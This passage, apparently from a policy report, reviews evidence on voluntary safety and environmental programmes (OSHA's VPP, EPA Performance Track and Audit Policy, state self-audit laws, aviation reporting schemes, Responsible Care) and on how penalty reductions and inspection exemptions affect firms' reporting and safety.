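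OSHA commissioned an evaluation after GAO's 2004 advice. The polling company Gallup sent a questionnaire to all 834 sites in the federal part of the programme, and 34 percent completed it. Nobody checked the injury figures these sites gave, and two-thirds of the report dealt with members' mentoring and outreach to other firms. GAO concluded that the results were neither reliable nor valid. In 2009 OSHA still had not compared members with similar non-members, and it told GAO that another evaluation was unnecessary because members' injury rates were low.

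### Deaths and violations at member sites

In *Model workplaces not always so safe* (2011), the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, counted at least 80 deaths at member sites since 2000. Investigators had found serious safety violations in at least 47 of these cases.

The count doesn't show that member sites are especially deadly. It comes to about 7 deaths a year among a workforce that, by GAO's figures, was around 520,000 in 2003 and 885,000 in 2008, or roughly 1 death a year per 100,000 workers. The national rate, calculated the same way, is about 5. That comparison is tilted in VPP's favor, because the national figure includes farming, trucking and other dangerous work that is rare at member sites. The count may also be too low. GAO found a site with a death that OSHA's regional offices had left off their list, and the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's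 *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information to Identify Participants* (2017) reported that OSHA lacked the information to identify members where contractors' workers had died.

OSHA's response to the deaths is more damaging to the programme. GAO identified 30 member sites where 32 workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Five sites left the programme, OSHA put five on probation for a year, and three were still under investigation. The other 17 stayed in until their next scheduled review. One of these had had three fatal accidents. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found ten violations connected with a death, seven of them serious.

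In mid-2007 OSHA began a special inspection programme for oil refineries, but Star members were exempt. The Center for Public Integrity's *Model Workplaces* found that seven workers had since died at five Star refineries, all of which had kept their status and therefore their exemption. VPP's main test, the rate of nonfatal injuries, is also weakest at refineries, because one with few sprains and cuts can still have an explosion.

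Some members had good safety rules but didn't follow them. After an explosion at a Tropicana juice plant in Florida, OSHA found that the plant had not fully implemented its programme for hazardous substances. The Center for Public Integrity reported that managers at an army depot where the lid of a pressurised tank killed a worker had known that people were ignoring the written procedure. Adopting a policy without changing daily practice is called symbolic adoption. Wade Smith, a former safety official for large construction contractors, told the Center that contractors in VPP were better than others at looking safe but were no safer.

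In a 2013 audit, the inspector general judged that 236 of 1,834 members, or 13 percent, were not fully protecting their workers. Of these, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average for at least two years. OSHA had cited the other 79 for serious, wilful or repeat violations after a death, a severe accident, a complaint or a referral. Most of the 236 stayed in the programme. OSHA's policy allowed a site with high injury rates to remain for up to six years, because the agency could take four years to establish that the rates were high and then gave the site two more to lower them.

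OSHA replied that an above-average injury rate doesn't prove that a site is neglecting its workers. That is reasonable, especially for small sites, where one or two accidents can push the rate above average. But the count of sites with violations is probably too low, because OSHA finds violations mainly by inspecting, and it seldom inspects a member unless something has gone wrong. The auditors also found 200 members overdue for a review. OSHA kept its records in at least 11 databases that didn't agree, so it could not tell the auditors exactly how many members it had.

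The Center for Public Integrity reported that, after its investigation, OSHA announced it would automatically remove members following a work-related death or an especially serious violation. Removal isn't automatic under OSHA's 2026 manual. The agency suspends a site's status after a worker's death and starts to remove the site if the death was work-related and led to citations, but the regional head can decide after a meeting that removal isn't warranted.

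### What supporters say

Some workers told GAO that VPP had brought a "mindset of safety" to their site, and at one site it had led managers to fix several hazards that workers had complained about for years. Several union officials told the Center that they liked the idea but thought OSHA had expanded the programme too fast and supervised it too little.

Union support for a site can fade after it joins VPP. ConocoPhillips's refinery in Ponca City, Oklahoma, joined at the program's second level, called Merit. Seven months later, a flash fire killed a worker there. OSHA cited the refinery for a serious violation but soon reapproved it. According to a union representative there, relations between managers and workers went back to being combative "once they got the flag". The union eventually withdrew its support, and VPP's rules then required the refinery to leave, even though OSHA had decided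 to keep it.

Members must help other workplaces improve, so supporters can also point to spillovers, as in the debate over 33/50. These spillovers could be real, but the Gallup survey, which covered mentoring at length, didn't measure whether injuries fell at the workplaces members had helped.

Cynthia Estlund, a law professor who favours such programmes, told the Center that they can work if regulators "ensure that no company is insulated from scrutiny". That condition is hard to reconcile with the reward, because exempting a company from routine inspections partly insulates it from scrutiny.

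### Performance Track

The EPA's Performance Track was similar. To join, a plant needed a system for managing its environmental effects, a good compliance record, and goals for improving beyond what the law required. In return, the EPA named it a leader, gave it low priority for routine inspections, and relaxed some of its paperwork requirements.

Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash surveyed and interviewed managers at Performance Track plants and at comparable plants that hadn't joined, to see whether members deserved the title. Members stood out mainly for their eagerness to deal with regulators and community groups. Coglianese and Nash did not find good evidence that members had better environmental results. A programme that asks for volunteers, reports and public meetings will attract plants whose managers like such things, and those plants may be no cleaner than others.

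The goals were also a weak test of which plants were leaders, because plants chose their own and one that promised very little could pass. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general reported that only 2 of 30 sampled members had met all their goals. Some of the other 28 may have met most of theirs, since a plant that met three goals out of four would still count as falling short.

In December 2008 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* accused the programme of honouring polluters. Lisa Jackson, who became President Obama's EPA head the following month, closed it in March 2009. The EPA had spent nearly nine years calling these plants leaders, so any plant's bad record embarrassed the agency too. VPP carried the same risk but was not closed.

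### What an inspection achieves

Exempting a workplace from inspections means losing whatever benefit they would have brought. That benefit is hard to measure by comparing inspected workplaces with others, because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident, so inspected workplaces have more injuries to begin with. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, even without an inspection.

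California's inspection data avoid this problem because the state's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection from 1996 to 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in a *Science* article with the same title as Levine's testimony, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency had not chosen. They matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and part of the state that had a similar number of workers.

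They measured injuries by workers' compensation claims, which are claims on the insurance that pays for injuries at work. Most earlier studies had relied on the injury logs that firms keep for OSHA. Inspectors often tell firms to keep these logs more carefully, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries when the firm is only recording more of them.

After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 percent compared with the control group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The margins of error are wide, from about 2 to 18 percent for injuries and from 8 to 51 percent for costs. The benefit seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove firms out of business, though the margin of error for sales runs from an 8 percent fall to a 9 percent rise.

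Levine estimated that an inspection saves very roughly $230,000 over five years in medical costs, lost output and lost earnings. The figure assumes that all these costs fall by 26 percent. If they fell by only 9.4 percent, as the number of injuries did, the same method would give about $86,000. Neither figure subtracts what firms spent on fixing hazards. A federal inspection in a similar programme cost OSHA about $3,400.

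The design falls a little short of the "gold standard" that Levine called it before Congress. The Department of Labor reviewed the article and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw but not selected, so they had to construct their own control group. Some of the controls may have been workplaces that the agency selected but inspectors then skipped. However, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

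The same three researchers later used a real lottery for OSHA inspections to study 13,251 workplaces with very high injury rates. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that in the analysis the team had planned in advance, serious injuries fell by 4 percent over about four years at the workplaces OSHA inspected, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections did nothing, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time.

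That is much less than Johnson and colleagues' published figure of 2.4 injuries, or 9 percent, over five years. The lower figure is also conservative, because it is not adjusted for the 24 percent of control workplaces that OSHA inspected in the following three years. A planner could reasonably treat the two figures as a range.

### What the exemption costs

These results can be used to estimate how many injuries OSHA fails to prevent by exempting VPP sites from inspections. Suppose 2,000 member sites have 145 workers each and one serious injury a year per 100 workers, for a total of 2,900 serious injuries a year. If an inspection cut injuries at one of these sites by the same percentage as in the federal study, it would prevent between 0.23 serious injuries (a 4 percent reduction lasting four years) and 0.65 (a 9 percent reduction lasting five). The total then depends on how often OSHA would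 have inspected these sites without the exemption.

| Yearly chance of a programmed inspection without VPP | Inspections given up per year | Serious injuries they would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 20 | 5 to 13 |
| 5 percent | 100 | 23 to 65 |
| 20 percent | 400 | 93 to 261 |

Without the exemption, VPP sites would probably have a higher chance of inspection than the overall rate of less than 1 percent, because they are larger than most sites and many are in heavy industry. But their low injury rates would keep them off some of OSHA's lists. For most members, OSHA therefore gives up few inspections, and the exemption can't be worth much to them unless they expect inspectors for some other reason, as the refineries did.

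OSHA could more than make up for the loss to members' workers by sending the inspectors to more dangerous workplaces. At workplaces like those in the federal study, the 100 inspections in the middle row of the table would prevent 80 to 240 serious injuries, several times that loss.

But VPP also takes up staff time. If OSHA reviews each of the 2,000 sites every four years, it makes 500 visits a year, each taking 12 to 20 working days of staff time, not counting the report. In the middle row, it would make five visits for every inspection it saved. GAO warned that VPP's growth was reducing the resources available for checking other workplaces. OSHA later said the programme had stretched its resources, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP*.

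The reviews may also prevent injuries, in which case a member's workers could be better protected than the table suggests. The studies of inspections can't show whether the reviews have this effect, because they measured the effect of surprise visits that could end in a fine. A VPP team comes by appointment to decide whether the site stays in the program.

In other ways the table may understate the harm from fewer inspections. Neither study measured how much the threat of an inspection helps keep workplaces safe. The harm is also greater at members that shouldn't be in the programme, since they have more injuries to prevent. And an average is a poor guide to rare disasters. At a refinery, missing one particular inspection in a thousand might do more harm than missing the other 999 combined.

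### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The US Department of Labor announced in July 2025 that it was expanding VPP again but did not say what the expansion would involve, according to Jenner & Block's *Recent OSHA Activity Provides Additional Mitigation Opportunities to Employers* (2025). A committee draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael Enzi Voluntary Protection Program Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Secretary of Labor to run such a programme. If it became law, OSHA could no longer close VPP on its own authority, the way the EPA closed Performance Track.

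OSHA's new manual took effect in June 2026 and added two honours for long-standing members. Sites with at least 15 years in VPP can become "Elite", and OSHA then reviews them only every seven or eight years. To qualify, a site must have had injury rates below its industry's average in each of the past five years, with no work-related death and no serious violation. These conditions are stricter than the ordinary ones, and the longer gap between reviews roughly halves the staff time OSHA spends on each site. But a site that OSHA doesn't routinely inspect can easily go five years without a violation on its record, and as an Elite member it could then go another seven or eight without any routine visit.

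OSHA plans to evaluate the Elite level after five years. The manual says the agency will consider ending the level if too few sites join or stay in it, but doesn't mention checking whether injuries rose at sites with fewer reviews.

The other honour, "Emeritus", is for sites with at least 25 years as Star members. They receive a letter of commendation and may buy a brass plate, but they leave VPP, stop sending in reports and lose their exemption from programmed inspections. Sites can refuse the offer and keep the exemption. The number that accept should give OSHA some idea of how much its longest-standing members value the exemption.

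## Reduced penalties for firms that report themselves

VPP and Performance Track were meant to reward firms with good records. Regulators also reward firms that report their own violations, usually by charging them a smaller penalty than if inspectors had found the violations. The regulator learns about problems it would have missed, and the firm normally has to fix them. It is hard to set a penalty low enough that firms report violations but high enough that they still try to avoid them.

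### How low the penalty has to be

In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out when a firm that knows it has broken a rule will report itself. If it keeps quiet, inspectors will catch it with probability *p* and it will pay a fine *F*, so silence costs it *pF* on average. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about the average cost, will report if the reduced penalty is no more than *pF*. With a fine of $10 million and a 10 percent chance of detection, the reduced penalty can be at most $1 million.

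A penalty set at the ceiling leads firms to report without giving them a new reason to break the rule, because a violator expects to lose $1 million whether or not it reports. The table shows what happens at other penalties if complying would cost the firm $0.8 million.

| Penalty for a firm that reports | What a violator does | Average cost of violating | Does the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
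| $2 million | Keeps quiet | $1 million | Yes |
| $1 million | Reports | $1 million | Yes |
| $0.5 million | Reports | $0.5 million | No |
| Zero | Reports | Zero | No |

In the bottom two rows, the firm commits the violation only because the penalty for a self-reported violation is so low, so the regulator learning of every violation doesn't show that the policy works.

Reduced penalties also let a regulator make fewer inspections, according to a review of the theory in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008). In an example with 100 firms, 30 find compliance too expensive and break the rule. A regulator that inspects 10 firms at random will catch 3 violators on average and collect $30 million in penalties. If it offers a reduced penalty of $1 million to firms that report themselves, all 30 violators report and pay the same total, and it needs to inspect only 7 of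 the other 70 firms to keep the odds of inspection at 10 percent. The economist Robert Innes added that firms that report also repair the damage, so 30 firms make repairs instead of 3.

Those 7 inspections will find nothing, because every violator has already come forward, but the risk of being inspected is what keeps firms reporting. If the regulator cuts inspections until the chance of detection is 2 percent, the ceiling falls to $0.2 million and firms facing a $1 million penalty stop reporting. The regulator could get them to report again by lowering the penalty to $0.2 million, but then any firm whose compliance costs more than that would be better off breaking the rule.

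Real firms must also pay to fix what they report. Suppose the repair costs $0.3 million and is included in the $10 million that a firm pays when caught. At a 10 percent chance of detection, silence costs the firm $1 million on average, so the reduced penalty can be at most $0.7 million if the firm is to report. At 2 percent, silence costs $0.2 million on average, which is less than the repair, so the firm will keep quiet even if the penalty is zero.

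Often the firm has to look for the violation first. If an audit costs $50,000 and has a one in ten chance of finding the violation, it pays for itself only if reporting saves the firm at least $0.5 million. That lowers the ceiling on the reduced penalty from $0.7 million to $0.2 million. A scheme meant to get firms to search for violations therefore has to cut penalties by more than one meant only to get them to report violations they already know about.

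A firm that finds a leaking tank can repair it and tell nobody. If inspectors can't detect the leak afterwards, the firm avoids the fine anyway, so a waived penalty gives it no reason to report. In Stafford's model, inspectors can't detect a violation once it is repaired, so firms report only to get fewer inspections in future.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

The EPA introduced its Audit Policy in December 1995. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists nine conditions for the full reward. The firm must have found the violation through a systematic search, not through monitoring the law already required. It must tell the EPA within 21 days and before it learns of any inspection or lawsuit. It must correct the problem, normally within 60 days, prevent it from happening again, and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeat violations, breaches of earlier orders or settlements,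 and violations that caused serious harm or imminent danger.

A firm that meets all nine conditions pays no punitive penalty. If it found the violation by chance but meets the other eight, the EPA cuts that penalty by 75 percent. In both cases the firm still owes whatever it saved by breaking the rule. A firm that skipped $0.8 million of required work and then reported itself would owe $0.8 million, so it would gain nothing by violating on purpose.

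This safeguard also gives firms less reason to report serious violations. Suppose the money a firm saved makes up 20 percent of the fine it would pay if caught. If it reports, it pays that 20 percent for certain, so it does better to stay quiet unless its chance of being caught is above 20 percent. Regulators inspected only 3 percent of hazardous-waste sites in 2001. At that rate, a site with a violation lasting five years has about a 14 percent chance of being inspected during that time. The 75 percent discount gives firms even less reason to report, because they still pay a quarter of the fine and so need at least a 25 percent chance of being caught for reporting to make sense.

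Filing a missing form, by contrast, costs almost nothing, so nearly all of the fine is punitive and the EPA waives nearly all of it. Firms should therefore use the policy mostly to disclose paperwork violations, and they did. According to Stafford, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined every case in the policy's public docket from 1994 to 1999 and found that over 90 percent of the violations disclosed concerned reporting and record-keeping.

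The penalties fit this pattern too. Stafford found from agency records that, from 2001 to 2005, the EPA waived the entire penalty for 97 percent of the disclosures for which it had penalty data, including the part it was supposed to keep under its policy. Either these firms had saved next to nothing by breaking the rules, or the EPA didn't collect what they had saved.

Paperwork violations can matter, because nearly all the research on 33/50 depends on forms that firms filed with the Toxics Release Inventory. Some firms also disclosed violations that went beyond paperwork, such as shipping hazardous waste to unauthorised sites and lacking pollution-control equipment (Toffel and Short, 2008, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*). But most of what firms disclosed to the EPA under the policy did not concern dangerous conditions.

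The EPA also heard from few firms. In 2001, 1,158 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities it regulated disclosed a violation. Among some 631,000 hazardous-waste sites, 325 did. Inspectors found violations at about a third of the sites they visited that year. They visit the worst sites more often, so the true rate across all sites is surely lower, but even if only 1 site in 30 had a violation, fewer than 2 percent of violators came forward. An earlier study by Stafford compared compliance with hazardous-waste rules before and after the policy began and found no significant evidence of improvement, though an improvement would have been hard to detect with so few firms taking part.

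### Whether inspections prompt firms to report

If Kaplow and Shavell are right, firms that expect inspections should report more often. Stafford's hazardous-waste data support this. Sites that regulators had inspected in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose a violation in 2001. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, similarly found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement.

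Another study, however, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the Audit Policy. Criminologists compared 551 companies that had used the policy in 1999 and 2000 with 551 picked at random from the thousands that the EPA had caught breaking the law in the same period. Large companies used the policy more, and use also varied with the type of violation. The criminologists concluded that regulators can do little to increase self-reporting.

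The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. The companies in the criminologists' second group were there because they had drawn the EPA's attention. If enforcement does frighten firms into disclosing violations, a comparison with firms that have just experienced enforcement could easily miss that effect. But every company in their study had a violation to report, whereas Stafford compared sites that disclosed with all other sites, many of which had nothing to disclose. Inspectors also tend to visit sites where violations are common, so frequent inspections and frequent disclosures could occur together even if neither causes the other.

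The evidence favours the view that inspections prompt firms to report themselves, though less strongly than the theory does. A regulator shouldn't assume that firms will keep reporting if it stops looking for violations.

### What firms did after reporting

Toffel and Short tested whether firms that disclosed violations went on to have fewer accidents. Firms are supposed to keep auditing themselves under the Audit Policy, and those that do should find corroded tanks and untrained staff before they cause a spill. Toffel and Short counted "one-time releases", which are toxic emissions outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank.

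They matched each facility that had disclosed with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. This gave them 688 facilities that disclosed and about 19,300 that didn't, all subject to the Clean Air Act. They followed both groups for up to five years and compared them using difference-in-differences.

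After disclosing, facilities had 20 percent fewer one-time releases than their matches, or about 0.35 fewer a year from a starting average of 1.7. Nearly all of the improvement was at facilities with clean recent records, where releases fell by 23 percent. At facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, releases fell by 7 percent, which could easily have been due to chance.

This is some of the better evidence that self-reporting is associated with real improvement. The two groups had followed similar trends before the disclosures. But matching can't rule out that a new manager ordered an audit, disclosed what it found and also had the tanks repaired. In that case the facility would have become safer even without the Audit Policy. The release data also come from the facilities' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, and each facility decides what counts as outside normal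 operations.

Toffel and Short were mainly interested in a different use of disclosure, identifying firms a regulator can trust. Many voluntary programmes require so little that any firm can join, so a regulator learns little from a firm's membership. Disclosure is harder, because the firm has to run audits and then admit to breaking the law. If disclosure predicts improvement, a regulator can use it to decide where to send inspectors, whether or not it caused the improvement. Disclosure did predict improvement at facilities with clean records, but the regulator could already identify those facilities.

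In a later article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel asked when firms keep their promise to police themselves. Firms were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, and if the firms had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. These two findings are compatible, since a firm can expect regular inspections without being threatened with sanctions. A firm that reports itself because the EPA has just written to its whole industry may do only enough to close the matter. Firms with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through.

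### Fewer inspections as a second reward

The EPA never promised that firms using the Audit Policy would face fewer inspections. When someone suggested, while an earlier policy was being drafted, that the agency consider audits in its enforcement decisions, it replied that agreeing to forgo inspections was "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". Firms seem to have received fewer inspections anyway, as Innes and Sam found for members of 33/50.

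Researchers disagree about which firms benefited most from disclosing violations. Stafford estimated that disclosing a violation in 2001 cut a typical hazardous-waste site's chance of inspection the following year from 1.87 percent to 0.04 percent. The drop was largest for sites with poor records, from 15.33 percent to 0.08 percent, which was slightly below the chance for sites with good records that had also disclosed. Toffel and Short found a much smaller effect in the Clean Air Act data, where inspections fell by 17 percent after disclosure. Inspections fell by 23 percent at facilities with clean records, but there was no detectable reduction at those with poor records.

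If Stafford's figures are right, the policy has a large loophole. A site with a poor record could report a missing form and almost eliminate its chance of being inspected for a year. If it was also hiding a violation that carried a $10 million fine and that any inspector would find, its expected fine for that violation over the year would fall from about $1.5 million to $8,000. Pfaff and Sanchirico had already suggested that firms might confess to minor violations as "red herrings" to distract regulators from something worse.

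Toffel and Short's estimate is more believable. Stafford's figures imply that regulators almost stopped visiting sites they had considered among the worst, simply because those sites had reported something. But a former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a red flag, and an inspector reasoned that a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others. Another inspector said that a disclosure would make her less suspicious.

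Stafford's results also depend on an instrument that may be invalid. Because sites choose whether to disclose, she needed an instrument for disclosure, and she used the presence of a state law protecting self-reporting firms from penalties. She found no direct link between such laws and inspections in her data, but other research, discussed below, found that the laws changed how often regulators inspected.

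Even a modest inspection reward for disclosure could change how firms behave. In Stafford's model, regulators keep a list of sites to watch closely, and a site gets off the list by passing an inspection or by disclosing an accidental violation, such as a leaking tank. Sites also choose whether to obey rules they can't break by accident, such as the rule against sending hazardous waste to an ordinary landfill. Without a reward for disclosure, some sites obey those rules because they fear being put on the list. Once they can get off it by disclosing a leak, some of them stop obeying those rules.

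In the model, the same reward also has a good effect: some sites that had neither looked for leaks nor obeyed the landfill rules start doing both when they are on the list, because getting off it has become easier. Which effect is larger depends on what compliance and audits cost each site, and nobody has good data on that. Stafford also notes that a site might report a leak that never happened to get off the list. She assumes that the regulator punishes false reports heavily enough to prevent them.

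A regulator could keep the reduced penalty and drop the inspection reward. It would probably get fewer reports, particularly of problems that firms can fix in secret. But firms would often fix those problems anyway, and inspectors would still visit the sites that had admitted violations.

### State laws that go further

Many US states passed their own laws to encourage firms to audit themselves and report what they find. The laws differ enough to compare modest rewards with generous ones. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of protection. Limited immunity copies the EPA's policy and reduces only the punitive penalty. Complete immunity removes all penalties for a violation that a firm reports. Privilege stops regulators and courts from using a firm's audit documents as evidence against it.

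Guerrero and Innes counted 43 states that had adopted immunity, privilege or both. Twenty-two offered complete immunity, and all of those except New Jersey and Rhode Island also offered privilege. Four offered privilege alone, and the other 17 offered only limited immunity. Guerrero and Innes tracked toxic air emissions and inspections in 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003.

| Protection | Emissions | Inspections |
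|---|---|---|
| Privilege | 15.7 percent lower | 5 to 15 percent lower |
| Limited immunity, small businesses only | 8.7 percent lower | Lower |
| Complete immunity | 11.7 percent higher | 7 to 17 percent higher |

This is roughly what Kaplow and Shavell's condition predicts. A modest discount leads firms to look for problems and fix them, while complete forgiveness removes much of the reason to prevent them. Regulators then seem to inspect more in response to the extra pollution. In other versions of the model, the effects of privilege and complete immunity were smaller but in the same directions.

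The laws differ in their conditions as well as their penalties. States with limited immunity usually set deadlines for disclosure and repair, and expect the firm to hand over documents and make employees available. States with complete immunity tend to require much less. Ohio, for example, requires cooperation only in investigating the violation that the firm reported. These looser conditions could account for some of the extra pollution.

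Nearly every state with complete immunity also had privilege, so the two estimates need to be read together. Privilege is linked to lower emissions and complete immunity to higher emissions. Added together, the estimates put emissions in a state with both laws about 4 percent below those in a state with neither. By these estimates, complete immunity cancelled most of the benefit of privilege, but the usual combination of laws didn't raise pollution. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because only six states had one law without the other.

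The evidence for limited immunity is the weakest. The 8.7 percent reduction applies to laws that cover only small businesses, and just two states had such laws. Laws covering all firms had a smaller effect, and its statistical significance varied across models. The summary of the published article, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes 2013), repeats the findings on privilege and sweeping immunity but omits limited immunity.

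The effect of privilege is surprisingly large for a rule about evidence, especially since Stafford found that privilege laws did not lead more hazardous-waste sites to disclose violations. Firms may have audited more and fixed what they found without telling anyone. That would benefit the public, but a regulator that judged the law by counting disclosures would miss it. The estimate may also reflect other differences between states with and without these laws. Guerrero and Innes measured emissions in pounds, so a few large industries in a few states could strongly influence the result, as large firms did in some studies of 33/50.

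### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators offer more protection than the EPA, mostly for reports of mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

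The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the following year NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports and removing the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

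Airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs for their own employees. Pilots or mechanics report mistakes to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union. The committee tries to agree on a remedy, such as retraining, and the FAA gives up most of its usual penalties. Employees also need protection from discipline by their employer. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the airline and the pilots' union failed to agree on when the company could discipline pilots who had reported mistakes.

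The third scheme, the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, covers the airlines themselves and is the most similar to the EPA's Audit Policy. An airline that unintentionally breaks a safety rule can avoid a civil penalty if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately, and agrees on a lasting fix.

These schemes have produced many reports, but their effect on accidents is uncertain. Federal auditors noted in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" for the scheme that began in 1975 (cited in Toffel and Short). Airline accidents have become much rarer since then, but aircraft, training and collision-warning systems have also improved. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when pilots become more willing to report.

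The better argument for the schemes is that they help people learn. Russell Mills and Dorit Reiss, in *Secondary Learning and the Unintended Benefits of Collaborative Mechanisms* (2014), studied the FAA's voluntary disclosure programmes and argued that, besides correcting the violations airlines report, the programmes teach the FAA and the airlines about risks. This is plausible, because a single report of a confusing approach chart can lead to a correction for every airline that uses it, whereas a fine would affect only one crew. But evidence that the programmes produce useful information does not show how many accidents they prevented.

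### Reporting a hazard and reporting harm

Kaplow and Shavell's condition helps explain why near misses and accidents need different treatment. Often only the crew knows about a near miss, so the chance of detection is close to zero, and the crew will report it only if the penalty for reporting is also close to zero. The regulator gives up little by setting the penalty that low, since it would rarely have caught the pilot anyway. Pilots also have a strong reason to avoid mistakes because they are on the plane, whereas the owners of a chemical plant may live far from it.

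A regulator is almost certain to learn of a crash even if the firm doesn't report it, so waiving the penalty for firms that do would weaken their motive to take care and bring little benefit. The regulator may still want to protect what people tell investigators about the causes, which it can do without waiving the penalty for the crash.

Reduced penalties are hardest to get right when the harm is hidden. A tank may leak into groundwater for years without anyone outside the plant noticing, and an AI incident might stay hidden in the same way. The EPA's Audit Policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. This protects deterrence, but it gives a firm with a serious leak less reason to report than a firm that failed to file a form.

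One compromise is to waive the fine but leave the firm responsible for the damage. If the fine is $10 million and the damage is $5 million, a firm that reports pays $5 million for certain, while a firm that keeps quiet pays $15 million if caught. A firm will therefore report only if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If the chance is 10 percent, the regulator would have to raise the total cost of being caught to $50 million to get a report, for instance by adding a heavy penalty for concealment. The regulator could instead find more of the leaks itself or charge the firm for only part of the damage.

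### Southwest's missed inspections

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 Boeing 737s. According to the FAA, those aircraft had made almost 60,000 flights since the inspections were due. This was the kind of hazard the disclosure programme was meant to uncover, and nobody had been hurt.

But Southwest flew the aircraft another 1,451 times in the nine days after it discovered the problem, although the programme required it to stop the violation at once. When it did the inspections, it found cracks in six of the planes. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline's maintenance knew that the flights were continuing and accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors objected, and the case became public in March 2008, when the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. Southwest settled the following year for $7.5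 million.

The Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress that the FAA office overseeing Southwest had become too close to the airline. The office relied on Southwest to report failures in its system for carrying out this type of required inspection, but it hadn't reviewed that system since 1999, a gap of eight years.

The case doesn't show that forgiving the missed inspections was a mistake, because without the disclosure programme Southwest might have kept quiet and the FAA might have taken much longer to learn about the cracks. The failure was that a single supervisor was able to grant the reward, and did so when the airline hadn't met the main condition for it. The inspector general recommended that a second, more senior official review each disclosure before the FAA accepts it and again before it closes the case.

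## How firms collect rewards without becoming safer

Most gaming doesn't require a lenient official like the one who accepted Southwest's disclosure. A firm can join a programme and change nothing, and a lax programme may attract the firms with the most violations to conceal. Firms can also report false figures, stage compliance during inspections, or improve only what the regulator measures. These forms of gaming show up differently in the data, and a remedy for one may not work against another.

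### Joining without effort

Much of the evidence on members that make no effort comes from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme. The main US trade association for chemical makers created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every company in the association had to take part. The reward was a better reputation, which the industry badly needed. In its polls, favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

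Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but none set a limit on emissions. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or just by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

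King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. By this measure, Responsible Care members were dirtier than other companies and improved more slowly.

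The finding that members improved more slowly is the less certain one. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, it was no longer statistically significant. But this analysis depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the 130 that were in the programme from the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

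Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instruments to correct for selection into Responsible Care. One instrument was based on conditions at a company's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more useful for the company. Its Louisiana plant then also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana.

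With this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

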